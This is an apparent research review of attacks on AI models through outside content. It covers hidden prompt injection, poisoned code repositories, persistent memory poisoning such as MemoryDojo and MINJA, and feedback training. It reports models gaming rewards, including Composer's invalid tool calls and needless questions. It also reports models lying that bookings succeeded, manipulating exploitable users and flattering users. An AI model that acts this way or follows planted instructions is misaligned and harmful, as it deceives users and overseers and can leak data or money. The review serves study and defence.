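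| Marchl and colleagues | April 2026 | Claude only, 20 responses to typical users' questions | 15% repeated | All 3 false answers cited Russian state-affiliated sites |
| NPR | July 2026 | 6 chatbots, 30 questions each | About 25% not clearly refuted | State-aligned sites about as often as in search results |

The percentages don't form a trend, because the claims, chatbots and scoring rules changed from test to test. They also don't measure how often ordinary users see such claims, since nearly all the questions were about topics already targeted by propaganda.

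### Text that a model obeys

A model gives a wrong answer when it repeats false information from a web page. In indirect prompt injection, the model follows an instruction on a page and can do something its user never asked for, especially if it can send emails or pay refunds.

Special markers in the model's input show where the operator's instructions, the user's message and a tool result begin, and developers train models to give less weight to commands in tool results. But the markers are part of the input too. The model processes every token with the same calculations, and any token can influence the next word. A well-designed database program receives the command and the customer's data separately, so it won't run a customer's name as a command even if the name looks like one. A language model lacks this separation and relies on a tendency learned in training, which usually holds but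 can fail on wording unlike the training examples.

The right response also depends on the task. If a user asks an agent to install a program using the program's online guide, the agent should follow the guide's instructions. If the user asks only for a summary of the guide, the agent should treat those instructions as information. A rule to ignore every instruction in outside text would therefore prevent the agent from doing many ordinary jobs.

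People who check a page may not see the instruction. A web page's formatting can hide a passage, shrink it or give it the same colour as the background. Browsers apply this formatting, but many extraction programs discard it and keep only the text, so the model receives words that no visitor sees. Comments in the page's code and descriptions attached to images can also reach the model this way. PDF files and formatted emails can contain hidden text too.

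Most hidden text is harmless. Image descriptions help blind users, and many sites hide answers until a visitor clicks on the question. An extraction program that dropped all invisible text would also lose this material, including the shop's full returns policy, which might sit behind a "read more" button.

### Poisoned code repositories

Coding agents take in a lot of outside material because they read, change and run a project's files. A malicious project can cause harm if the agent just misses the harmful code during its normal work, even if the project gives it no instructions and doesn't convince it of anything false.

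In *Trojan Horse*, Yang, Hou and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They took 136 harmless public repositories in nine programming languages and made versions containing hidden malicious code. Coding agents then worked on ordinary tasks in these versions, such as fixing a bug or setting up the software. The hidden code was meant to send out private data, delete important files, replace security settings or install a backdoor, which gives an attacker a way back in later. The researchers counted an attack as successful only when an automatic check confirmed that the harm had occurred.

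The tests covered four harnesses, the programs that give a model its tools and run its commands. Backdoors succeeded more than 90% of the time on every harness. Replacing security settings succeeded 65–94% of the time, and data theft and file deletion succeeded 41–85% of the time. Across all four kinds of harm, the success rate was 75% for DeepSeek's harness, 74% for OpenClaw and 65% for Anthropic's Claude Code.

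These rates are for a persistent attacker who can practise on the same agent. The researchers allowed repeated attempts on each repository, and needed an average of about five to insert a backdoor and eight to steal data or delete files. In a comparison on DeepSeek's harness, a crude version of the attack with a single attempt stole data 2.9% of the time and never deleted the files.

The researchers collected 384 repositories that had worked against one agent and tested them on others, using 12 models. Data-theft repositories developed against Claude Code succeeded 78.6% of the time on the other three harnesses, while those developed against the other harnesses succeeded 32.3% of the time on Claude Code. An attacker may therefore get the best results by developing attacks against the most cautious agent. But every repository had already fooled at least one agent, so the transfer rates are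 higher than they would be for a typical malicious project. The experiment also did not measure how many public repositories contain such code.

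## Memory that carries planted content into later sessions

A misleading web page usually affects only the conversation in which an assistant reads it. But an assistant with memory may save something from the page, and the saved note can influence later conversations about other things. This can happen even if the user never opens the page again or its author has taken it down.

### Retrieve, act, write

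An agent with memory goes through three steps in every session. In the retrieve step, the software searches the memory for entries that seem relevant to the user's new request and adds them to the model's input. In the act step, the model answers or uses its tools, and may read emails, web pages and files on the way. In the write step, usually at the end of the session, the software turns a record of what happened into new or changed entries. For session number t, this amounts to

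retrieved entries(t) = search(memory(t − 1), request(t))

memory(t) = update(memory(t − 1), record(t))

Outside text gets into memory through the session record, which typically contains tool results as well as the user's request and the model's reply. If the agent opened a stranger's email during the session, the same memory update processes both the email and the user's own words.

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email that falsely claims the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory that follows the email may leak one invoice, but an agent with memory may store the claim as a user preference and forward every later invoice as well. In later sessions, the stored claim appears among the user's genuine preferences, often with nothing to show that it came from an email.

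There are several ways for this to happen. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, describe four routes by which agents write to memory:

- The agent follows an explicit request to remember something. The request may come from a document, as in indirect prompt injection.
- The agent follows a standing rule, such as an instruction to save relevant or important information. A false refund policy is certainly relevant, so a rule this vague does not keep it out.
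- The software saves a summary when a conversation ends or outgrows the model's input limit. Summarising instructions rarely separate what the user said from what a web page said, and a claim that appears in several places looks important.
- The agent turns a completed task into a reusable procedure, often called a skill. Some agents keep refining their skills and treat every run without an error as proof that the steps are right, including a planted one.

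Dash and colleagues tested six kinds of attack on two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, and reported an average success rate of 50.46%. They count an attack as successful if the planted content, or a paraphrase of it, ends up in the agent's memory. Agents that read and wrote memory more freely were easier to poison. Some of the planted texts contained no commands and read like ordinary facts, so a filter for suspicious instructions would have little to detect.

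*When AI Remembers Too Much* (2025), by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrates the whole sequence. The researchers built a travel assistant on Amazon's Bedrock platform, gave it memory and a tool for reading websites, and had a user ask it to read a page about national parks. Hidden text on the page targeted the program that summarises each session, so the user still got a normal answer about the parks. But the session summary now contained the attacker's instructions, and Bedrock adds such summaries to the assistant's instructions in later sessions. The assistant then sent the user's conversation history to a server the attacker controlled.

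Developers can keep Bedrock memories for up to 365 days. In the demonstration, the damage was limited to one person because each user had a separate memory. The researchers had left Bedrock's optional filters off, and Amazon told them that turning on its prompt-attack filter gives effective protection.

An attacker may not even need the user to open a link. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) studied office assistants that process incoming email automatically in *When Agents Remember Too Much*. In their example, the attacker emails a false new address for a colleague. The assistant stores the address and, when the user later asks it to write to that colleague, sends the message to the attacker. Across five agents and four models, the planted content reached the memory about 98% of the time and later affected behaviour about 60% of the time. The storage rate is much higher than Dash and colleagues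 found, perhaps because these agents tend to record every interaction.

### One planted text in five memory systems

Yang and colleagues released the MemoryDojo benchmark in November 2026. It follows a single planted text through a series of later tasks and compares several memory designs. The benchmark consists of 155 trajectories, each a series of 3 to 60 tasks. The agent starts a new session for each task but keeps the same memory throughout the trajectory. The tasks cover office work, travel, banking and the workplace chat service Slack.

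The researchers planted the text only once, in one tool result in the first session. It was meant to make the agent do something specific, such as transfer $10 to a certain account or recommend a certain hotel. For every later session, the researchers checked whether the agent retrieved the text and whether it took the intended action. The agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna.

After the first session, the text can influence the agent only through memory. The share of later tasks affected is therefore the product of two rates:

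later tasks affected = retrieval rate × rate of acting once retrieved

With a memory system called A-MEM, for example, the agent retrieved the planted content in 89.84% of later tasks and acted on it in 23.39% of those, or about 21% of all later tasks. The table covers the 93 trajectories that stay within one domain. Its last column gives results for texts the researchers optimised for each memory system.

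| Memory system | What it mainly stores | Retrieved in later tasks | Acted on once retrieved | Later tasks affected | Later tasks affected, optimised text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | Linked notes on each session | 89.84% | 23.39% | 21.02% | 44.01% |
| Memora | Facts linked to the original session records | 86.18% | 23.65% | 20.38% | 29.76% |
| Letta | Core notes that are always in the input, plus a searchable history | 64.88% | 23.59% | 15.30% | 46.26% |
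| Mem0 | Facts extracted from each session | 56.70% | 13.93% | 7.90% | 21.02% |
| Graphiti | A graph of people, things and their relations | 33.43% | 23.21% | 7.76% | 9.31% |

With the unoptimised text, most of the difference between systems comes from retrieval. Once the planted content was retrieved, four of the five systems acted on it at almost the same rate, between 23% and 24%. Storage explains little, since the same four stored the content in about 98% of trajectories or more. Mem0 stored it in only 60.75%, probably because it reduces a session to a few facts. Graphiti stored the content nearly every time, but its search returns short statements about relations, which often left out the planted instruction. Its low rate is largely a side effect of this search method.

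The optimised texts worked better in all five systems, but the gain ranged from less than 2 percentage points for Graphiti to 31 for Letta. Nearly all of Letta's gain came from the rate of acting on a text once retrieved, which rose from 23.59% to 64.06%. Its retrieval rate rose only from 64.88% to 72.21%, which by the two-part formula would have brought the share of affected tasks to about 17% on its own. These results apply to an attacker who knows which memory system the target uses, because the researchers tailored each text to one system.

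Systems with similar shares of affected tasks can also differ in how those tasks are spread across trajectories. With the unoptimised text, 21% of tasks were affected on A-MEM and 15% on Letta, but 46% of A-MEM trajectories had at least one affected task after the first session, compared with only 17% of Letta trajectories. On Letta, the text failed in most trajectories, but where it worked, it probably affected most of the tasks that followed. This fits Letta's design, which includes the core notes in the model's input every time, whatever the user asks.

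The model matters as much as the memory system. Yang and colleagues optimised the texts against GPT-5.6-Luna, then reused them on three other models. On Letta, GLM-5.3-Flash retrieved the planted content in every later task but acted on it in only 15% of them. GPT-5.4-mini acted on it in 49% of later tasks with Memora and 0.28% with Graphiti. Texts optimised for these other models might work better on them. To know its own risk, a company would have to test its model and memory system together.

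### The original entry and its copies

Planted content can return in a later session because the original entry is still in memory, which Yang and colleagues call persistence. It can also return because later sessions have produced new entries that repeat it, which they call propagation.

Suppose the online shop's assistant has stored the false preference about forwarding invoices. The next time it handles an invoice, it retrieves the entry and sends a copy to the outside address. The record of that session shows the assistant forwarding the invoice, and the memory update may store this as a normal step. If it does, the memory contains both the false instruction and a precedent for following it.

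The copies in the experiment came from what the agent said and did, or from a memory system revising older entries based on new ones. They did not come from the software re-saving retrieved entries, because MemoryDojo leaves those out of the session record.

With the unoptimised text on A-MEM, 60% of the sessions that retrieved planted content retrieved only the original entry, 8% only copies, and 32% both. With the optimised text, the shares were 37%, 13% and 50%. In all five systems, the share of those sessions that retrieved at least one copy was higher with the optimised text, by 15 to 31 percentage points.

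Deleting the original entry just before those sessions would still have left a copy available in about 40% of them on A-MEM, or 63% with the optimised text. An operator cleaning the memory would therefore have to find and remove the copies too.

Yang and colleagues suggest that several entries with the same message may make an instruction look like an established requirement, so the agent follows it more readily. That is plausible, but causation could also run the other way, because an agent that follows an instruction more often will produce more records of having followed it. The experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations.

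### Mixed tasks and fuller memories

In the trajectories described so far, the agent did one kind of work and started with an empty memory. Most real assistants do several kinds of work and already have memories from earlier use, and both differences weaken the attack.

Another 31 trajectories mix tasks from all four domains. In these, the planted text affected between 2.73% (Graphiti) and 14.29% (Letta) of later tasks. The effect was concentrated in the domain the text was about. On A-MEM, for instance, the text affected 22% of later tasks in that domain but 3.5% in the others. An instruction about bank transfers is less likely to be retrieved when a user asks for a rental car, and the agent is less likely to act on it if it is.

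In four of the systems, the planted content affected a smaller share of tasks more than 30 sessions after it was planted than in the first ten. On Letta, the share stayed at about 15% throughout.

For the final set, the researchers reused the 31 mixed trajectories but first loaded each memory with a long history of harmless conversations, averaging 48 sessions and about 500 messages. The planted text then affected between 0% and 5.32% of later tasks.

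| Memory system | Retrieved, no earlier history | Retrieved, long history | Later tasks affected, no earlier history | Later tasks affected, long history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 69.99% | 37.98% | 8.24% | 4.66% |
| Memora | 74.42% | 44.18% | 8.44% | 5.32% |
| Letta | 55.66% | 7.94% | 14.29% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 38.02% | 19.38% | 6.43% | 2.58% |
| Graphiti | 13.17% | 5.32% | 2.73% | 1.54% |

These figures can't be compared with the 46% for Letta in the first table, because part of that drop comes from mixing the tasks. The history itself cut the share of affected tasks by 37% to 60% in four systems and reduced it to zero in Letta. On A-MEM and Memora, the rate of acting on the planted entry once it was retrieved hardly changed, so the protection came from the entry having to outrank many more harmless ones. Extra correct passages protect a search index in much the same way.

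Letta's result is harder to explain. Yang and colleagues think the notes already in its core memory may influence which new information gets added. A separate test fits this view. When the researchers planted the optimised text halfway through the single-domain trajectories instead of at the start, Letta's share of affected tasks fell from 46% to 7%. Mem0's share rose slightly, from 21% to 25%, so a partly filled memory does not always reduce the effect.

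The low percentages are less reassuring if the attacker needs only one success. On Memora, the planted text affected only 5.32% of later tasks in the test with long histories, but 45% of the runs had at least one affected task. The share of tasks affected is probably the better measure of harm for a biased hotel tip, but the share of runs is the better measure for a bank transfer.

A regular user also builds up many more than fifty conversations in a year, so a planted text could face more competition in a real memory. But a real attacker could plant several texts, and MemoryDojo tested only one at a time.

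### Effects that appear later

A test that covers only the session in which an agent first reads a planted text can miss most of the damage. In MemoryDojo's single-domain trajectories, agents using A-MEM followed the optimised text in 19% of the sessions in which they first read it and in 44% of later tasks. In all five systems, however, the unoptimised text had a stronger effect when first read than in later tasks.

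*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) studies delayed attacks on an assistant's memory. A document makes the assistant store an invented fact about the user, such as a preferred brand or a habit of uploading files to a certain site, and nothing happens until a later conversation touches on the subject. The attack works only if the assistant stores the false memory, retrieves it later and then acts on it.

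Models differed most in what they stored. When the model controlled its own memory, GPT-5.5 stored 99.8% of the false memories about preferences, beliefs and style, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 64.2%. For false memories meant to change how an agent uses its tools, GPT-5.5 stored 91.5% and Claude stored 6.5%. When an attempt failed, Claude more often refused openly, whereas other models usually ignored it.

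To study the later stages separately, the researchers put false memories among genuine ones and started new conversations, half of them on subjects related to the false memories.

| | Related subject | Unrelated subject |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved, false preferences and beliefs | 90–95% | 3–8% |
| Used once retrieved, false preferences and beliefs | 42–85% | 0–6% |
| Retrieved, false memories about tool use | 94–98% | 13–18% |
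| Used once retrieved, false memories about tool use | 60–89% | 6–17% |

A false memory about invoices would do little while the user plans a holiday, and the user would have no reason to suspect it. In conversations on related subjects, with all three stages combined, attacks on preferences and beliefs succeeded 41–74% of the time across six models, and attacks on tool use 3–66%. The 3% presumably belongs to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which seldom stored a false memory about tool use but acted on 60% of those it retrieved for related tasks.

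These figures are for a system in which a separate model selects relevant memories. According to Pulipaka and colleagues, ChatGPT puts every stored memory into the model's input, which would make retrieval certain. They also tried attacks by hand on public websites. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the false memory in 24 of 25 cases, and Kimi in 22 of 25. They chose attacks that had already succeeded in the laboratory, so the live tests show that the problem exists in real products, but not how often attacks typically succeed.

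Slow changes are especially hard to spot. A University of Calgary researcher and a colleague examined 2,614 simulated attacks on agents with memory, as he describes in Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories*. Some attacks changed the agent's behaviour gradually, and others took effect only after a trigger. Both kinds could pass checks of one step at a time. *DriftGuard* (2026) reviews related attacks, including one that stores several fragments that are harmless alone but harmful when the agent retrieves them together, so reviewing the entries one by one would not reveal it.

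These studies measure delay in sessions or steps, so they don't show how many days or weeks a planted entry would last. That depends on how often someone uses the assistant and on its expiry rules, such as GitHub's 28-day limit for unused entries.

### MINJA and its critics

In the attacks described so far, the planted text arrives in something the agent reads. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces MINJA, an attack in which the attacker is an ordinary user who only asks the agent questions. The attack requires an agent that keeps one memory for all its users and consults earlier questions and answers as examples.

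In the medical version, the attacker asks about patient A and adds a claim that A's data are now stored under patient B. The agent answers with B's data and stores the question with its own reasoning. The attacker repeats the question, each time with less of the added claim, and the agent imitates its earlier records. Eventually the memory contains questions about A that look normal but are stored with reasoning that leads to B. When a doctor later asks about A, the agent retrieves those records and may return B's prescription instead.

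Dong and colleagues tested agents for health records, web shopping and general-knowledge questions. On average, 98.2% of the attacker's questions produced a poisoned record, and 76.8% of later questions about the victim led to the substituted reasoning. The second rate ranged from 57.0% for swapped patients to 98.9% for swapped shopping items with GPT-4o.

In January 2026, Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues objected in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* that these conditions were idealised, because the agents began with almost nothing in memory. They repeated the patient attack on a health-record agent. On GPT-4o-mini, it succeeded 62% of the time with an empty memory, but only 6.67% of the time with six genuine records in place, two of them about the same patient. On a small Llama model, the rate fell from 53% to zero. They argue that a hospital system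 with millions of records would be far harder still to poison.

The objection has some merit, but it rests on a small experiment with one pair of patients. The attacker asked two poisoned questions, or four in some runs, whereas Dong and colleagues chose 15 per pair. The result also depended on how many records the agent retrieved per question. When it retrieved ten instead of three, the success rates went back up to 38% for GPT-4o-mini and 27% for Llama.

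The original paper contains evidence on both sides. As the number of harmless questions from other users rose from 25 to 100, MINJA's success with swapped patients fell from 68.9% to 31.1%. With swapped medications it fell only from 95.6% to 88.9%, and with shopping items from 98.9% to 97.8%. Dong and colleagues think harmless records crowded out the poisoned ones because the patient questions were short and very similar.

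The number of genuine records competing for the same question seems to matter, and the total size of the memory may matter less. A hospital might hold millions of records but only two about a patient who arrived yesterday. The critics' test included two such records, which were probably more useful to the agent than the other four. Neither study tested a memory close to the size of a hospital's.

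MINJA's assumption that all users share one memory limits the attack more than the number of records does. Torres and colleagues call the assumed attacker unrealistic for personal assistants, because a stranger would need the user's login to query the user's agent. Dong and colleagues reply that many agent designs share memory, and that an attacker could take over an account where memory isn't shared. One example they give of shared memory, ChatGPT's "Improve the model for everyone" setting, concerns training and does not put one user's memories into another user's chats. GitHub's repository facts are a better example, although only people with permission to change the code can create them.

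The online shop would be at risk if its customer assistant learned from all its conversations in one shared memory. A customer who repeatedly asked about returns and said that the period is now 60 days could then affect the answers other customers get. If each customer had a separate memory, that customer would mislead only their own assistant.

### Attempts by ordinary businesses

The clearest evidence from outside the laboratory is Microsoft's February 2026 review of links with prefilled promotional prompts, a practice the company named AI Recommendation Poisoning. In 60 days of email traffic, Microsoft found over 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries.

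All the cases involved real businesses rather than criminal hackers. The businesses included health, finance and legal services, recipe sites and one security vendor. The most aggressive prompts were written to save whole passages of marketing copy in the AI's memory, not just a note that the company was a trusted source. Sending them took little skill, because free software adds "Summarize with AI" buttons containing such prompts to a website. Its makers advertise it as a way to build a "presence in AI memory".

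Microsoft counted only attempts and did not report how many people clicked, how often an assistant saved the entry, or whether any later recommendation changed. The rates from MemoryDojo cannot supply these figures, because its planted text arrived in a tool result, whereas a prefilled prompt looks to the assistant like a message from its user. An assistant that had learned to ignore every command in outside text might still follow a prefilled prompt.

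Microsoft showed one successful case, but only in a demonstration with an invented website. According to The Decoder's description of the screenshot, the assistant's memory recorded that it had summarised an article from the site and treated the site as the user's preferred source of productivity advice.

The figure probably undercounts attempts, because it covers only links that passed through email, and many of the buttons are on ordinary web pages. Pixel Envy's *A.I. Responses Under the Influence of Marketers* used the details in Microsoft's report to find a dozen live examples easily.

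Criminal use appears to be rare so far. In November 2026, David Kasabji of the security company Conscia said in IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* that researchers, not attackers, were still responsible for most known cases. He expects attackers to adopt the technique as a quiet way to keep access to a system, since no malicious program has to keep running. The lack of reported attacks is only moderately reassuring, because a planted entry may have no visible effect for months. By then, the user may not connect a strange recommendation or a misdirected email with a page that the assistant once summarised.

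## Training on ordinary user behaviour

When a company trains a model on user behaviour, its customers influence the next version, often without noticing. When a shopper likes a reply or a programmer keeps a suggested line of code, they leave a record that training software can turn into a reward.

The best-known early failure involved deliberate abuse. In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that talked to people on Twitter, and withdrew it within a day because users had got it to post racist messages. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack. In some of the worst posts, Tay was only repeating what users had told it to say. In the more recent cases below, users behaved normally, but the models still changed in ways nobody wanted.

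### From a reaction to new weights

Users give some feedback deliberately, such as a thumbs-up, but much more comes from what they do after getting a response. If a programmer deletes the assistant's code or writes "that's not what I asked for", the software can count this against the response.

Developers have to interpret such behaviour before training on it. When a user corrects a draft, the corrected text can serve as an example to imitate, as the preferred version in a pair with the original, or as the basis for a score. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) analyses several algorithms for learning from edits and finds that none is always best. Clicks can mislead because people tend to click whatever comes first in a list. Alibaba's Qwen App suggests further changes after a user edits a picture, and its training on clicks accounts for each suggestion's position. According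 to *What to Edit Next* (2026), the full training method raised the click rate by 32.7% over the baseline in a 14-day test with millions of users per group.

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe the full process of training a model on user reactions at Meta. They used the heart emoji, or "Love" reaction, that people can add to replies from the Meta AI chatbot. They chose it partly because people who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot in their second week.

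Users put a heart on only about one message in a thousand, so the researchers trained a separate reward model to predict how likely a response is to receive one. They used a million examples, a tenth of them with hearts. The reward model can score responses that no user has seen. In the last step, preference tuning, it picked the best of four responses to each prompt. A penalty kept the new version close to the old one. Two further reward models scored helpfulness and safety on separate sets of prompts.

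At the online shop, a promise of a late refund would probably score well, so training could make such promises more likely even if no customer had ever read one.

Han and colleagues found a similar bias in their reward model, which gave low scores to some proper refusals because people rarely put a heart on one. Filtering the training data helped only slightly, so they relied on the safety reward to compensate.

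### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, in cycles of about five hours. Each cycle starts with billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current checkpoint, according to a March 2026 account by Jackson and colleagues. Software turns these interactions into rewards and adjusts all the model's weights. Cursor then runs tests on the new checkpoint, including its own CursorBench, and deploys it if they show no significant decline.

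Speed matters because rewards describe what one particular checkpoint did, so they are most useful for correcting that checkpoint. Training on older data might keep reinforcing a behaviour after more of it has stopped helping. Each cycle also needs a lot of data, because individual reactions are noisy.

Cursor ran an A/B test that gave different groups of users different versions of Composer 1.5. The model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%. The account doesn't include the number of users or a margin of error. The first two measures closely resemble the user reactions Cursor trains on, so they are better evidence that the training produced the reactions it aimed for than that the code improved.

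The training also produced two behaviours that Cursor did not want. The first involved tool calls, the commands Composer uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded every example that contained an invalid call, and Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. This probably happened because training discouraged valid attempts at hard tasks, which mostly failed, but not the discarded attempts. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

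The second problem was needless clarifying questions. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, so a bad edit could lower its reward, while asking a question instead of making a risky edit carried no penalty. Questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward, asking more of them never became a disadvantage. Without a correction, the share of responses that edited any code would have dropped steeply. Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward.

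Jackson and colleagues accept that live training can give a model more mistakes to exploit, since any step between the user's reaction and the final reward can contain one. But they argue that real users also make such exploits easier to catch. A model that cheats in a simulation simply gets a higher score, whereas a person who needs working code will object, and each objection serves as a bug report.

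One reason to prefer real users to simulated ones is that a model can sometimes detect that it is running in a fake environment, as Federico Cassano says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*. Another is that existing benchmarks poorly measure some qualities that matter in practice, such as communication style, as Cursor found with its later Composer 2.5.

Still, Cursor's own two examples don't fit the argument well. Both behaviours spread because the reward didn't penalise them, regardless of what users thought. Cursor caught the second by monitoring how often Composer edited code, and doesn't say in its account how it discovered the first. Jackson and colleagues also say their argument holds only if the reward truly captures what users want, and models exploit a reward where it doesn't.

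The argument is probably strongest when users see the result quickly. A crash will annoy a programmer within minutes, but a security hole may cause no trouble for a year, and until it does the programmer has no reason to remove the code.

### Hearts and goodbyes at Meta

Users rewarded a fault in a live test by Han and colleagues, who trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in how much weight the heart predictions had. Each version answered at least a million user prompts.

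| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in heart reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase raised the chatbot's rate from about 100 hearts per 100,000 messages to 128. Its tone became more cheerful, and it began to say goodbye too early. People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely to receive one. The most heavily trained version sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to someone who was still writing. Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

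The reward model had predicted hearts very well, with a correlation of 0.95 between its scores and the hearts users gave across ten earlier versions of the chatbot. The problem was that hearts are an incomplete measure of a good answer. The researchers found the goodbyes by reading responses and counting words, while users' reactions kept improving. The helpfulness score comes from another reward model, trained on expert annotators' judgements, so the 16% drop doesn't measure how much worse ordinary users found the answers.

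### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's update that made GPT‑4o more flattering shows the same problem at a much larger scale. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the episode, reported that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

Besides the new thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal, the update included changes meant to make better use of memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. In its longer report of 2 May 2025, OpenAI says it believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement).

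In an invented example, a user describes a poor business idea, and the model drafts an honest reply and a flattering one. The honest reply gets a higher score from the primary signal but a lower predicted user rating. Each reply's total reward is a weighted sum of its primary score and its predicted rating.

| Reply | Primary score | Ratings score | Total with weights 0.9 and 0.1 | Total with weights 0.7 and 0.3 |
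|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.69 |

The scores stay the same, but the flattering reply wins once ratings count for more. OpenAI has not published its actual weights.

User approval influenced the update again when the company chose which version to release. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) is a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. It reports that engineers built many candidates and A/B tested a handful with the best intelligence and safety scores. A version known internally as HH was the clear winner. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily, but this kind of test can't catch a fault that users like.

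OpenAI's other test results also looked good, but none of its release tests measured sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. In the remaining check, experienced staff tried the model themselves, and some said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI says that none of them explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more worried about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a clearer warning. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users, and three employees said the team had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. In both accounts, OpenAI put users' approval ahead of the testers' doubts, which the company later said was the wrong call.

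The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained about absurd praise. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI says the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday the company had concluded that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began fully restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

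Real users exposed the failure within days, as Cursor's argument would predict, but only after other users had approved the same model in the A/B test. On Cursor's fastest schedule, OpenAI could have released nine more checkpoints in the two days it needed to recognise the problem.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and wrote only that the changes "may have played a part". It described no experiment that repeated the training without the ratings. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI internally reached a firmer conclusion, that the training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked.

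The new ratings signal may not fully explain the sycophancy. The version OpenAI restored, GG, was also sycophantic, and chief executive Sam Altman said publicly that "the last couple of" updates had this fault. In its first statement, OpenAI also described thumbs ratings as a regular part of how it shapes its models. Ratings may have affected GG too, or another cause may have made both versions sycophantic.

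The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. HH was in general use for only a few days, so it can't explain conversations that went on for months. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI pourrait enfin corriger le plus gros problème de ChatGPT*, OpenAI faces at least 13 lawsuits over GPT-4o, but the reports behind them do not establish that the model caused the harm.

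OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in August 2025 and says it gives sycophantic answers less than a third as often as earlier versions. Some users found it cold. Schechner (2026) reports in *Inside OpenAI’s decision to kill the AI model that people loved* that one of them cried when the company prepared to retire GPT-4o altogether. Commercial pressure also continued. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

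### Simulated users and targeted harm

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on user ratings could teach a model to harm only the users who would reward it for doing so. They published the study months before the GPT-4o update.

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model with safety training, and used other language models to play the users and rate its replies. The simulated users wanted emotional support, a travel booking, advice on a risky choice or an opinion on politics. After each round, the researchers trained the model on conversations with especially good or especially bad ratings, and they continued until the ratings stopped rising.

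At first, all the users gave exploitable feedback, meaning a harmful reply could earn a good rating. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the booking conversations, the booking tool always failed, but users couldn't see its output and gave poor ratings when the model reported an error. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip.

Williams and colleagues then made most users in the emotional-support conversations sensible. Even when only 2% were exploitable, the model learned to recognise them from background information in its input. It encouraged these users in harmful plans, such as taking drugs or committing violence, and gave the other 98% proper advice. This earned the highest total reward because the exploitable users rated harmful advice highest, while most people preferred sound advice.

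Such a model is hard to detect from its average behaviour across all users. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained with 2% exploitable users scored the same as the original. Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harm but improved the test scores, so the model looked safer than it was. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training helped in several settings. In the booking conversations, however, the model stopped lying about bookings but began steering users away from making them.

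Larger Gemma-2 models, with up to 27 billion weights, also became more harmful. When the researchers had a trained model write out its reasoning before answering, the reasoning nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

The experiment shows that ratings can produce this behaviour, but not how often they do so in real products, because the researchers designed the users' weaknesses and no real person rated anything. The background information also made the exploitable users easy to spot, often by implying that they were gullible, although the effect persisted when the researchers left such hints out. A deployed assistant could get similar information from its memory of a user. In its report on GPT-4o, OpenAI said that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect.

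### Ratings from real users

Later experiments confirm that people often prefer an agreeable assistant. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 participants talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, then chose one to continue with. The sycophantic AI was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it were more likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) found that participants rated an objective assistant 3.66 for respect on average and an extremely sycophantic one 4.47. Ratings for an assistant with its ordinary behaviour did not differ significantly from those for the sycophantic ones, so approval may fall mainly when a model is made blunter than usual.

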